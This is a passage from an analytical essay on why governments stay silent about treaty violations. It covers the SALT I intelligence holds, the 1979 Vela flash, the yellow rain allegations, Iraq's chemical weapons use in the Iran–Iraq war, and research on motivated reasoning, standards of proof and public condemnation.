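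The White House thought the committee had chosen its documents unfairly. Marsh and Hyland wrote that the selection did not "objectively portray or explain" the procedure. They had some reason to complain, since the committee paid little attention to what Washington had said to Moscow. But they also used their memorandum to plan how to limit the political damage, with advice on briefing congressional leaders before the story spread.

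When the committee's report leaked, Kissinger denounced it as a new version of McCarthyism. His claim that the government had pursued the compliance issues is more credible than his account of who saw the intelligence, because Washington raised each of the main disputes with Moscow.

### Whether the holds prevented a response

The hold on the silo report did not stop the United States from complaining, because Nixon had the information and used it. It is harder to judge whether the holds stopped complaints about the disputes of 1974. Washington took no complaint to the two governments' Standing Consultative Commission until a special session that opened on 28 January 1975, six weeks after the holds ended.

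The Defense Department says in its paper that restricting the intelligence did not delay any complaint. It concedes that the policy may have appeared to cause delays, and that by encouraging rumours the policy may have been "somewhat self-defeating". The department wrote the paper to answer critics, so its denial needs support from other sources.

Some of the delay occurred because the evidence was hard to interpret. McCrory told the senators that although the Soviets first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, analysts could not work out its volume with any precision until later. Graybeal added that officials had argued about how to approach the problem.

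The SA-5 radar is the case where delay is most likely to have done harm. In April 1974 analysts connected its signal with missiles re-entering the atmosphere, the kind of test at issue. Washington complained in February 1975, and American intelligence did not detect the activity after the end of that month. An earlier complaint might have stopped it sooner. But analysts were only "reasonably confident" by early 1975 that the radar was an SA-5, and the published documents do not show whether any of the items held in 1974 concerned it.

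The United States nearly did not raise the radar issue. On 14 January 1975 a member of the Verification Panel wrote that he was concerned about the panel's decision not to raise the air-defence tests, but the American commissioner did raise them late in the special session. The memorandum may have changed the decision, though the surviving evidence does not prove it. If it did, the episode is a practical argument against holds, because officials cannot object to a decision about evidence they have not seen.

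Graybeal told the senators that the United States had not been hesitant during his time as commissioner, and that it had "good and sufficient reasons" for waiting over the SA-5. Censors removed what he said next. He knew the cases as well as anyone, but he was also one of the officials from whom the White House had withheld information in 1973. He could therefore speak with authority about how the government handled the complaints that reached him, but less so about whether the holds had kept other complaints from reaching him in time.

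### Zumwalt's charge

Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who had been a member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when Nixon signed SALT I, was more concerned with what the White House knew in 1972 than with the holds. He told a Senate subcommittee that the government had information confirming that the Soviets would commit a violation by deploying the SS-19, and that the Joint Chiefs had not known of it. Andrews (1984), in *Kissinger Allegedly Withheld Soviet Plan to Violate SALT I*, reports that Zumwalt blamed "the White House level" and thought the information would have significantly reduced the chance that Congress would approve the agreement. Zumwalt learned of the information only after he retired in July 1974.

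Zumwalt would not describe the information or name anyone. Unnamed sources told Andrews that it was an intercepted call from Brezhnev's limousine in May 1972, in which Brezhnev discussed the missile with a weapons expert. They also said that Kissinger had kept it secret. A spokesman for Kissinger called this "a malicious untruth."

The minutes of March 1975 may contain a trace of the intercept. Kissinger recalled that Brezhnev had agreed in Moscow to allow no increase in silo size, and that a Soviet official named Smirnov had withdrawn the offer the next day. Censors have deleted the lines that follow, which may describe the call but could equally concern something else.

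Andrews's sources also said that American negotiators did not know about the SS-19, but that claim is doubtful. Graybeal, who had worked on the talks, told senators in 1979 that the Americans clearly knew that new and probably larger missiles were coming. He thought the Soviets had rejected the American definition of a heavy missile because they knew how big the SS-19 would be. He said nobody working on the problem should have thought that the limit on silos would solve it.

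If Graybeal was right, the negotiators could see the gap in the agreement without an intercept. But the Joint Chiefs and Congress may have had a more favorable view of the agreement. Zumwalt said the White House had assured the Joint Chiefs that it would treat the American statement on heavy missiles as part of the agreement, although it knew this was not so. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had told Jackson in writing that the Soviets could increase the volume of their light missiles by only about 30 per cent. Graybeal acknowledged that some official explanations had implied that the American statement settled the matter.

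Officials who wanted the agreement approved had made it sound stricter than it was. This charge is better supported than the claim that Kissinger covered up a violation. When the SS-19 appeared, these officials could not accuse Moscow of breaking the agreement without relying on a rule Moscow had openly rejected. Calling the missile legal would have meant admitting that their assurances to Congress had been worth little.

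Jackson pressed Kissinger on this point in a letter of 22 August 1975, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. He wrote that Kissinger and others had promised to treat any significantly larger missile as a violation, and asked why the administration was ignoring that pledge. Jackson had been asking Kissinger to testify since March. In a cable on 23 August, the State Department reminded Kissinger that he had agreed in principle to appear but had refused to let his staff arrange a date with Jackson's subcommittee.

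## The view that governments misjudge evidence they do not want to believe

A government can play down a violation in good faith, because its officials think the evidence is weaker than it is. Kissinger's critics, by contrast, assumed that he understood the evidence and hid it. One cause of this misjudgement is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to favour the conclusion one wants. An official who does this looks hard for flaws in the unwelcome report and accepts the first innocent explanation that sounds reasonable.

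### Expectations and wishes

The political scientist Robert Jervis made misperception a major subject in the study of foreign policy with his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. He argued that leaders fit new information into what they already believe about another state. The same ambiguous move looks threatening if they think a rival is aggressive and routine if they think it is cautious. Jervis didn't regard this as simply irrational. Nobody can make sense of scattered reports without some prior idea of what is happening, and scientists also discount an odd result that contradicts a well-tested theory.

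Jervis distinguished the influence of expectations from that of wishes, and doubted that wishful thinking was as common in politics as people suppose. Officials who negotiated a treaty usually both expect and want the other side to keep it. If they dismiss a report of cheating, a historian can seldom tell whether their expectations or their wishes were responsible.

### Experiments on politicians and officials

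Experiments can separate them better. In a survey that began in November 2014, researchers tested 954 Danish local councillors. One version gave councillors figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and asked which school had done better. Some arithmetic showed that 84 per cent of parents were satisfied with one school and 75 per cent with the other, so the question had a correct answer. Some councillors saw the schools labelled "public" and "private", a distinction that divides Danish politicians. Others saw only "A" and "B", and their answers showed how well people with different politics read the figures when they had no reason to prefer either answer.

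Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports that when schools had political labels, councillors tended to misread figures about them if the right answer went against their views on private provision. The same happened with road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery, and voters responded in much the same way.

Councillors' prior attitudes affected their answers more when they had more figures to read, although the researchers had expected more evidence to overcome the bias. Perhaps a longer list gives people more figures to choose from.

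In a related experiment, Christensen and Moynihan tried a different remedy by making people justify their judgement. This reduced bias among the public but not among politicians. One possible explanation is that people with strong opinions go into politics. Another is that politicians get used to holding their position whatever the evidence. Christensen and Moynihan lean towards the second, because the citizens most interested in politics responded best to the remedy. They admit that they did not design the experiment to settle this.

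*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) studied 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, a group closer to intelligence analysts than Danish councillors are. They made 63,130 estimates of the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Statements to which they gave a 90 per cent chance were true only 57 per cent of the time, while those to which they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. The error was larger at the top of the scale, so the officials were especially prone to believe false statements. In a compliance dispute, this could lead officials to believe wrongly either that a partner was cheating or that it was complying, depending on which statement they began with.

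The study measured quick answers to survey questions, and the officials had no obvious reason to want one answer rather than another. It is therefore evidence of overconfidence and not of wishful thinking. Written intelligence judgements also look different from quick answers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* summarises three studies of them:

- David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts about the Middle East and found them underconfident.
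- Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates. They were very overconfident at first but improved over the years.
- Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found a mixture of both errors in 99 American forecasts.

A government may also play down a violation because its analysts are underconfident, even if nobody wanted to disbelieve the evidence. If the analysts report 70 per cent confidence when the evidence supports 90, a cautious government may say nothing.

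The Danish results probably apply better to the policy officials who make compliance findings than to the analysts who give them evidence. Analysts have time, written standards and colleagues who may disagree. Policy officials are more like the councillors because they have publicly defended a position that the evidence may undermine. They also choose which caveats in an intelligence report to take seriously.

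### How much proof is enough

A government may read the evidence fairly and still keep quiet because it wants to be very sure before it accuses anyone. Suppose a false charge would cost it 9 and a missed violation would cost it 1. If p is the probability that the partner has cheated, silence has an expected cost of p, and an accusation has an expected cost of 9(1 − p). The government should accuse when

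p > 9(1 − p)

If a false charge would do a government nine times as much harm as a missed violation, it should accuse its partner only when the probability of a violation is above 0.9. For a government that either mistake would harm equally, the threshold is 0.5. Neither government is fooling itself about the evidence, but the first needs stronger evidence because it has more to lose from a false charge.

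Bias lowers p itself, the probability officials assign to cheating. Suppose they start by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the partner is cheating, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then receive a report that is nine times as likely if the partner is cheating as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by nine gives 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. An official who doesn't want to believe the report may count it as only three times as likely, which gives odds of 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. His mistake was in how he read the report, not in starting at 10 per cent, which the partner's record may have justified.

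With a threshold of 90 per cent, both readers keep quiet, and an outsider cannot tell them apart. If missing a violation became twice as harmful as making a false charge, the threshold would fall to one third, and only the fair reader would speak up.

After a second independent report of the same strength, the fair reader is 90 per cent confident that a violation occurred. The reluctant reader is only 50 per cent confident, and needs four reports to reach 90. Bias of this size delays an accusation but does not prevent it. In the Danish experiment, however, the bias grew with the amount of evidence, which suggests that real cases could be worse.

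The arithmetic does not measure how much harm each mistake would do. Nancy Gallagher, who has written a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that adequate proof is a political standard. According to the summary of her argument in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), instruments' detection limits and false-alarm rates narrow the range of reasonable opinion, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

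In early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Neither number was based on seismology. Opponents of a ban could assume that hiding an explosion in an underground cavity would be easy, while supporters could point out how hard it would be and how much a country would lose if caught cheating.

Officials can also choose a standard of proof because it leads to the conclusion they want. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. SIPRI quotes an analysis which found that many of the officials who used this argument opposed any such ban. An official who would rather not accuse a partner can similarly demand proof that nobody is likely to find.

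### The Vela flash

On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light, the kind a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces. It came from somewhere in an area 3,000 miles across that included the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and the southern tip of Africa. Vela satellites had recorded 41 such flashes before, and later data had confirmed that all of them were nuclear explosions, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006). The main suspects were Israel and South Africa, acting alone or together. Both belonged to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

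President Carter had good reasons to hope for an innocent explanation. Six months earlier he had brokered a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel. Burr and Cohen (2016) argue in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* that a confirmed Israeli test could have undone the treaty, and that imposing sanctions on Israel would have been a political catastrophe. The United States had also avoided acknowledging Israel's arsenal since Nixon's time and was trying to negotiate nuclear limits with South Africa.

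At first most officials thought the flash was a nuclear test. The CIA asked three scientists to look at the data, and they found it consistent with a nuclear explosion. One of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, wrote that he would bet 2 to 1 that it was a test. He also suggested that a larger group look for other explanations.

Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, then appointed a panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at MIT. The panel's early results made officials "somewhat skeptical" that there had been a test, according to *Evening Report* (1979), a White House note of 9 November. The panel had found signals in the satellite's records that resembled those from nuclear explosions but had other causes.

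The panel finished its report in May 1980 and concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. Press (1980), in *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, gave the panel's reasons. Nobody had found persuasive supporting evidence, similar signals had appeared before without a nuclear explosion, and this signal had peculiarities. The satellite carried two light sensors of different sensitivity, and the ratio between their readings should have been about the same for every explosion, but this time it was different. The panel thought a small meteoroid had probably hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight.

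Those are respectable reasons, but many government scientists rejected them. The Defense Intelligence Agency put the probability that a single meteoroid had caused the signal at less than one in a hundred billion. That estimate is less decisive than it seems because it depends on a model of how meteoroids behave. A fair assessment would also compare it with the chance that a secret test would produce mismatched readings and leave no fallout that aircraft could find.

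Jack Varona, a senior official at the agency, called the panel's report a whitewash "due to political considerations", according to *Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979* (Martin, 1980). He relied partly on recordings of underwater sound, which the Naval Research Laboratory had traced to the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. The laboratory finished its report after the panel had finished its own.

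Later work has supported the critics. In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright (2018) reanalysed the acoustic data and evidence of radioactive traces, and concluded that a small nuclear test was a plausible explanation.

Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* describes what some of the participants said at a 2019 conference. Richard Muller, a member of the panel, recalled that everyone on it initially believed there had been a test and changed their minds as they studied the data. He took the suggestion of political pressure as an insult and accused the critics of confirmation bias. If his memory is right, the panel did not begin by resisting the unwelcome conclusion.

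Jerry Mullins, who had analysed South Africa's nuclear programme for a government laboratory, recalled asking Ruina in 1985 why the panel had never listed the possible explanations with probabilities that added up to one. Ruina replied that his job had been "to see if there was any other explanation". Muller objected that Ruina did not speak for the rest of the panel, and its charter did ask for a review of all the data, including any that pointed to a test. But if Ruina saw his job that way, the question itself may have biased the panel's work, because eight honest scientists who set out to find an alternative explanation will quite likely find one.

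John Despres, then the CIA's senior officer for nuclear proliferation, thought nobody had needed to apply pressure. He said the standard of proof for taking action was much higher than the intelligence could meet, and that this was "generally convenient, both politically and diplomatically".

The documents partly support Despres. In October 1979 a State Department official wrote that even a 15 to 30 per cent chance of a technical malfunction would make a big difference. This suggests that 70 to 85 per cent confidence in a test would not have been enough for strong action. Press's memorandum shows that the standard of proof can depend on the consequences of a mistake. He wanted the government to keep its sensors sensitive enough to give occasional false alarms rather than miss a real explosion. A false alarm from a satellite takes up some months of scientists' time, but Carter might have lost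 his peace treaty if he had falsely accused Israel.

Accusing Israel also required evidence that Israel was responsible. The CIA at one point put the probability of a test at more than 90 per cent. But an official might have been 90 per cent sure of a test and thought that either Israel or South Africa had carried it out alone. If the two seemed equally likely, that official would have been only 45 per cent sure that it was Israel. Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on nuclear proliferation, told a congressional committee that October that there was as much evidence against one country as against the other, "i.e., none."

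Officials who knew South Africa's programme well had more reason to suspect Israel. Weiss argues in *Israel's 1979 Nuclear Test* that the South Africans were not yet advanced enough to carry out a small secret test.

Carter does not seem to have persuaded himself that there had been no nuclear test. On 27 February 1980, weeks after the panel reported its first conclusions, he wrote in his diary of a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb. This was the scientists' view and may not have been his own. But he knew that the case for a test was stronger than his government's semi-official position suggested, and he left that position in place. A high standard of proof and ordinary political caution therefore explain his silence better than self-deception does.

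Self-deception is more plausible in how officials treated unwelcome leads. In February 1980 Ruina himself passed on information from an Israeli missile engineer at MIT that pointed to Israeli involvement. An aide to Press met him, and the State Department then called the information "quite speculative". The information may well have been speculative, but Cohen and Burr found that officials decided not to pursue the lead. If the flash was a test, as later evidence suggests but does not prove, the panel's report falsely reassured Washington.

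### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons that its allies in Laos and Cambodia were using against rebels. If he was right, Moscow was violating the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker 2001) examines how the American government reached this conclusion and why many scientists came to reject it.

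Most of the reports came from Hmong refugees, a people from the mountains of Laos whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists during the Vietnam War. They described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid, after which people bled, vomited and died. By the end of 1981, the reports from Laos described 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths. The Carter administration protested privately in 1979 and early 1980, and published its evidence when the accused governments rejected the protests.

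Army laboratories found no known chemical weapon in the samples. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a military toxicologist, noticed that the symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, toxins from mould that grows on grain. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota then found trichothecenes on leaves from Cambodia. Haig made his accusation about two months after Watson suggested the idea.

In January 1982 a British government scientist examined some yellow rain under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials fitted this into their theory by suggesting that the Soviets had added pollen to carry the toxins into victims' lungs, and Watson called it "a very clever, clever mixture."

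The Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues explained the yellow spots more simply, as the droppings of wild honeybees. The pollen in them came from local plants that bees visit. The grains were hollow, as if something had digested them, and neighbouring spots on the same leaf contained different kinds of pollen. In 1984 Meselson and two bee specialists went to Thailand and watched swarms produce yellow showers that covered an acre or more.

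The pollen should have made officials less confident, because it was much more likely to appear in bee droppings than in a manufactured weapon. Instead, they assumed that Soviet ingenuity explained the pollen, and so did not count it against the charge. This is the updating mistake described above, but here it favored a finding of guilt.

The other evidence also weakened. An American army laboratory tested more than 80 samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes. British scientists found none in about 50 environmental samples and 20 samples of blood and urine.

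The interviews turned out to be unreliable. American officials had asked leading questions, Hmong leaders had chosen many of the witnesses, and refugees hoped that cooperation would help them get asylum. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin reviewed the records of 217 interviews and found that only five people had described the full set of symptoms in Haig's report.

From 1983 to 1985 a team from the State and Defense Departments questioned some of the refugees again and found little or no confirmation. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) report in *Yellow Rain* that the government did not publish these doubts and kept making the charge in its reports to Congress on Soviet violations, including the one for 1987. The government was now playing down evidence that the Soviet Union, its rival, might be innocent.

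Defenders of the charge have some good replies. Trichothecenes can disappear from a leaf within a week, so a negative test months later proves little. The reported attacks also matched other intelligence about where Vietnamese and Laotian forces were fighting, even though bees live all over the region. And general suspicion of Moscow was justified, because the Soviet Union did have the huge secret germ weapons programme that Pasechnik later described.

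Nobody ever recovered a shell or bomb fragment with toxin on it. Ken Alibek, the defector from Biopreparat, said he could not imagine the Soviets making large amounts of these toxins without his knowledge, though he did not know every part of the programme. The public evidence is now strongly against Haig's charge, although government forces may have used tear gas or some other irritant.

It is harder to say whether officials were lying or mistaken. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, told the Senate in 1991 that the agency had distorted the evidence for political reasons. Three army scientists wrote in 1994 that the government had made the charge public too soon, "for maximum political effect". Yet Watson and two other analysts who had worked on the case still defended their conclusion when Tucker wrote in 2001. By then the Soviet Union had been gone for ten years and the analysts had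 little to gain politically, so they probably believed it.

Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official, defends the charge as a reasonable response to uncertainty. He argues that thousands of lives were at risk and that "the world is not a courtroom". By the earlier calculation, missing a violation would have done great harm, so the threshold for speaking should have been low.

Tucker partly agrees. He thinks a government may voice concern when a violation is more likely than not, but should come closer to the criminal standard of proof when it asks others to impose penalties. A low threshold would have justified Haig in saying that the reports were alarming and needed investigation, but not in presenting a new and weakly tested theory as established fact.

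At least fourteen other countries investigated the reports, but only Britain, Canada and France publicly supported Washington. Australia was openly sceptical. Most of the rest said nothing about their findings, partly because they feared that the dispute would damage arms control talks. Governments that doubted the charge therefore had some of the same reasons to stay silent as governments that detect a violation.

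In 1979 an Israeli test would have endangered Carter's main foreign policy achievement, and his government settled on an explanation that avoided the problem. In 1981 a Soviet violation would have confirmed what Reagan's officials already believed about Moscow, and they accepted evidence that they should have checked first. Motivated reasoning can produce false reassurance or false accusations, so it explains silence only when the people judging the evidence would rather find their partner innocent.

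## The view that silence encourages more cheating

A government may keep quiet about a violation to protect a treaty, a source or its own reputation. The violator often cannot tell why the government is silent, but it knows that it broke the rule and faced no penalty. Critics of this silence expect the violator to cheat more as a result, and expect other states to copy it if they find out.

### Iklé's doubts about democracies

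The best-known version of this argument began with Fred Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. Iklé argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains from cheating. He took this further in a January 1961 magazine article, "After Detection—What?", when the debate about a nuclear test ban was mostly about how to detect secret tests.

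An example with invented numbers shows how much deterrence depends on the response. Suppose cheating is worth 10 to a state whether or not anyone catches it, the chance of detection is 0.9, and the penalty is 50. If the injured government always responds, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 50, or 45, which is more than the gain from cheating. If it responds to only one detected violation in ten, the expected penalty falls to 4.5, which is less than the gain. Perfect detection would raise that figure only to 5, so better satellites would not deter cheating if the government still responded so rarely.

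Iklé expected that democratic governments would often ignore violations. The defence analyst Brad Roberts summarises Iklé's reasons in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001). An injured government may think its long-term policies matter more than responding to a past violation. It could build the weapons the treaty had kept it from building, but the violator would then be no worse off than if there had been no treaty. A response strong enough to deter violations would require what Iklé called a "double sacrifice": higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race. Voters would accept this only if they found the evidence authoritative and impartial, and those who feared nuclear war would probably resist it anyway. Iklé had little faith in world opinion as a substitute, because people forget so quickly.

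### Wallop and the Western habit

In a 1983 article, Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican on the intelligence committee, argued that Washington was behaving much as Iklé had feared. William Clark, President Reagan's national security adviser, recommended the article to Reagan that October in a memorandum now in the Reagan Library's file *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983).

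Wallop reworked Iklé's reasons to explain a habit he traced back to the democracies of the 1930s. Like Kissinger's critics, he thought leaders were protecting their reputations and the next negotiation. He added that politicians doubt they can convince the public unless the violator confesses. A leader who declares a violation must also propose a new policy, which will cost money and frighten people. Allies give one another excuses to wait. Meanwhile the violator builds up its arsenal, which makes good relations with it seem more important. If Wallop was right, waiting makes an accusation politically harder even when the evidence is getting stronger.

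His historical example, taken from Iklé, was the British leader Stanley Baldwin. Baldwin later admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him from saying that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German arms after the First World War. His main point, in a speech of November 1936, was that voters would have rejected a call to rearm. He is therefore a good example of a leader avoiding the policy that an accusation would have required.

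Wallop's article is weaker as evidence that silence encourages cheating. He thought the Soviets had gained most by replacing single-warhead missiles with new multiple-warhead ones, which he did not consider a direct violation of SALT I. A firmer response to violations would not have prevented a gain that the agreement allowed. Wallop also thought that arguing about compliance distracted senators from the military balance. He did not compare democracies with other governments, and in the yellow rain affair an American administration had just accused Moscow too readily.

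Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, offer more direct support. They studied Germany under the Versailles treaty, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea. They conclude that the likelihood of detection did not deter the Soviets from building the radar, because Soviet leaders assumed the American response would be bearable. This is the calculation Iklé had described. But all four cases involve states that cheated, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, so the cases cannot show how often the fear of a firm response stops a state from cheating.

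When Roberts returned to Iklé's question, the United States had joined more than thirty arms control agreements, many with their own complaint procedures. Roberts thought governments were better equipped to respond to violations than in 1961, but he found few cases in which they had restored compliance without a change of regime. He quotes an American defence secretary who called the Standing Consultative Commission "a diplomatic carpet" for Soviet violations.

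Roberts also saw a problem with large treaties, because any one violation threatens only a minority of members. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, as did East Asian states in Iraq's. After the yellow rain allegations, many allies also distrusted American evidence, although Roberts suspected that some found it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing the violator.

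Roberts worried most that if Iraq and North Korea both got away with cheating, other states would decide that arms control was a "paper tiger". Events have only partly supported him. After the 2003 invasion, American forces discovered that Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons soon after the 1991 Gulf War, according to Koch and colleagues. International pressure on Iraq had therefore achieved more than Roberts could have known. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, but no other member left the treaty in the next fifteen years.

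### What Washington knew about Iraq's chemical weapons

Iraq's war with Iran is a harder test of this view, because Iraq's cheating worsened over several years while Washington was helping it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, to which Iraq and the United States both belonged, bans the use of chemical weapons in war but does not provide for inspections or penalties. Iraq attacked Iran in September 1980, and by mid-1982 it was on the defensive. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Washington was officially neutral but did not want Iran to win, and that it began to support Iraq.

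On 1 November 1983 Jonathan Howe, a senior State Department official, told Secretary of State George Shultz that new information confirmed "almost daily" Iraqi use of chemical weapons. According to another department document from that month, Iraq had used lethal agents as early as October 1982, though it is unclear when American officials learned this.

The administration had decided only to monitor the programme closely. The State Department gave as its reasons American neutrality, the sensitivity of sources, and the low chance of success. Neutrality was a poor reason, because Howe's own bureau had written in October that Washington had already modified its neutrality in Iraq's favour. The concern for sources is more believable. Iran was preparing a case for the United Nations but lacked proof, and much of it was in CIA files, according to a *Foreign Policy* investigation carried by The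 Gazette. But the CIA also knew the secret might not last, and warned in a top secret report that November that Iran was increasingly likely to capture a mustard gas shell with Iraqi markings, HuffPost reported.

Howe and his colleagues thought the United States had to respond somehow to keep its opposition to chemical warfare credible. They recommended speaking to Iraq privately, partly to deter it and partly to avoid surprising it with any later public statement. Washington protested that month. In December Donald Rumsfeld, then a presidential envoy, met Saddam Hussein in Baghdad and did not mention chemical weapons. But he told the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that their use was one of the things making it difficult for Washington to do more for Iraq.

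According to a State Department paper written a year later, Iraq stopped using chemical weapons after the November protest and started again in February 1984. This may be a small success for private pressure, but the pause may have had more to do with the fighting than with the protest. The department had predicted in November that Iraq would use the weapons again if Iran threatened to break through its lines, and by February Iraq was expecting a major Iranian attack.

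### The public condemnation of March 1984

In early March American officials held back 22,000 pounds of a chemical that Iraq could have used to make weapons, and warned Baghdad that they would soon condemn Iraq publicly. In their statement on 5 March, they concluded that Iran's charges were true but also criticised Iran for trying to overthrow the Iraqi government. American diplomats in Baghdad reported that the Iraqis seemed stunned.

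Four UN specialists arrived in Iran eight days later. The United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General* (1984) describes how they supervised the removal of liquid from an unexploded bomb, which Iraq had reportedly dropped on 13 March. Laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified the liquid as mustard gas. A second sample, reportedly from an attack on 17 March, contained the nerve agent tabun. That evidence was weaker because Iranian soldiers had collected the sample and the specialists never saw the bomb. If the dates are right, Iraq used chemical weapons again within two weeks of the American condemnation.

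The specialists were asked to find out whether chemical weapons had been used in Iran, but not who had used them. American diplomats also helped keep Iraq's name out of the UN's response. On 14 March Washington told its delegation to seek "no decision" on an Iranian resolution condemning Iraq or, failing that, to abstain. Iraq's representative in Washington, Nizar Hamdoon, asked for a mild Security Council statement that did not identify the guilty country. On 30 March the council issued a statement that condemned chemical weapons without naming Iraq. A State Department official noted that it contained "all three elements Hamdoon wanted".

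On the same day, the department announced controls on exports of chemical weapons ingredients to both countries. When reporters asked whether Iraq's conduct would affect American efforts to improve relations, the spokesman said it would not. The United States and Iraq restored full diplomatic relations that November.

### From 1985 to Halabja

Iraqi attacks continued. In April 1985 a doctor who had examined Iranian patients for the UN reported that mustard gas had injured soldiers the month before, according to *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war*. That month Iraq told the Secretary-General in a letter that it would use "all means available" against a new Iranian attack, according to an Iranian statement published by Iran Watch. In early 1986 UN investigators attributed the attacks to Iraqi forces and found them heavier than before. This time the Security Council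 condemned Iraq by name. UN missions found further use of chemical weapons in 1987 and 1988.

In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, an Iraqi Kurdish town that Iranian and Kurdish forces had just captured, and killed several thousand people, mostly civilians. Iraq tried to blame Iran, and some American intelligence officers and officials repeated the claim, according to the Wilson Center. A Wilson Center study of Iraq's internal records found no attempt in them to hold Iran responsible. Some of those who blamed Iran argued that the victims showed signs of cyanide poisoning and that Iraq did not use cyanide. But Iran had told UN experts about possible Iraqi cyanide attacks two years earlier, according to The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, although the experts found this hard to confirm.

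By then Washington was helping Iraq as well as keeping quiet. *Foreign Policy* found that American officials had given Iraq intelligence about a coming Iranian offensive, knowing that Iraq would respond with chemical weapons. Rick Francona, an American military attaché in Baghdad in 1988, said that the Americans "already knew" the Iraqis would use nerve gas, although the Iraqis never announced it.

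### Whether a stronger response would have stopped Iraq

Iraq used chemical weapons more heavily as the war went on, and the United States did little to punish it, but this does not prove that the weak response caused the escalation. Saddam Hussein's government feared defeat, had learned to make the weapons with help from foreign companies, and used them especially against Iranian offensives. It could also get arms from the Soviet Union and money from the Gulf states, so American pressure alone might not have stopped it. Iraq continued to use chemical weapons after public condemnation in 1984 and 1986.

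On the other hand, Iraqi officials worked hard on the wording of a UN statement, so they clearly cared what others said about them. Washington also had a lot it could withhold, including loan guarantees, intelligence and diplomatic relations. Iraq would probably have used gas whenever Iran was about to break through, but a serious threat to cut off American help might have limited later attacks, especially those on Kurdish civilians, which did less to save Iraq from defeat. The evidence that unconditional help encouraged Iraq is stronger than the evidence that silence did.

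The muted response may also have encouraged Iran to develop chemical weapons. In March 1984 a UN official warned that the Iranians might make them if other governments did not condemn Iraq, and the speaker of Iran's parliament had said much the same in public. Iran later acknowledged that it had developed a chemical weapons capability towards the end of the war. In the model in which publicity causes reactive violations, silence prevents them by keeping a threatened state unsure whether its rival is cheating. But Iranian soldiers already knew that Iraq was gassing them, and they learned from the muted response that the ban would not protect them.

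### Research on public condemnation

A few cases cannot show what condemnation usually does, so political scientists have compared many countries. Most of this research is about human rights. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and measures criticism from the UN, the news media and Amnesty International. Criticized governments often improved political rights afterwards, but seldom reduced killings and torture, and sometimes increased them. Hafner-Burton suggests that some governments could not control their own security forces, while others used terror to offset the political concessions they had made.

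Matthew Krain's *J'accuse!* (2012) is more encouraging. Krain studied genocides and political mass killings between 1976 and 2008 and found that international criticism tended to make them less severe.

Critics choose which governments to condemn, which makes the effect of condemnation hard to measure in both studies. If critics concentrate on governments whose abuses are getting worse, condemnation will look useless or even harmful. If they speak up when they expect a government to give way, it will look more effective than it is. Criticism also attracts investigators, who may uncover abuses that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Researchers can adjust for differences between countries that they can measure, but private diplomacy and a ruler's determination are hard to measure.

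The selection problem would be worse in arms control. Witnesses and victims can report a massacre, but one government may hold all the evidence of a secret missile test. If that government stays silent, the case never enters the data. An arms violator may also have more to lose by complying, since it would give up a weapon it thinks it needs against a rival. And when the accuser is that rival, as Washington was for Moscow, the accused government can more easily dismiss the charge as propaganda. The human rights findings are therefore a reason to doubt that condemnation alone reliably works, but they are a poor guide to how much it would affect an arms violator.

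Research on nuclear weapons is closer to the subject, though it deals with sanctions rather than words. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller found that after Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible in the late 1970s, states that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start nuclear programmes, though sanctions mostly failed to stop programmes already under way. A study of only the states that Washington punished would miss this success, because it would leave out the states that the threat deterred.

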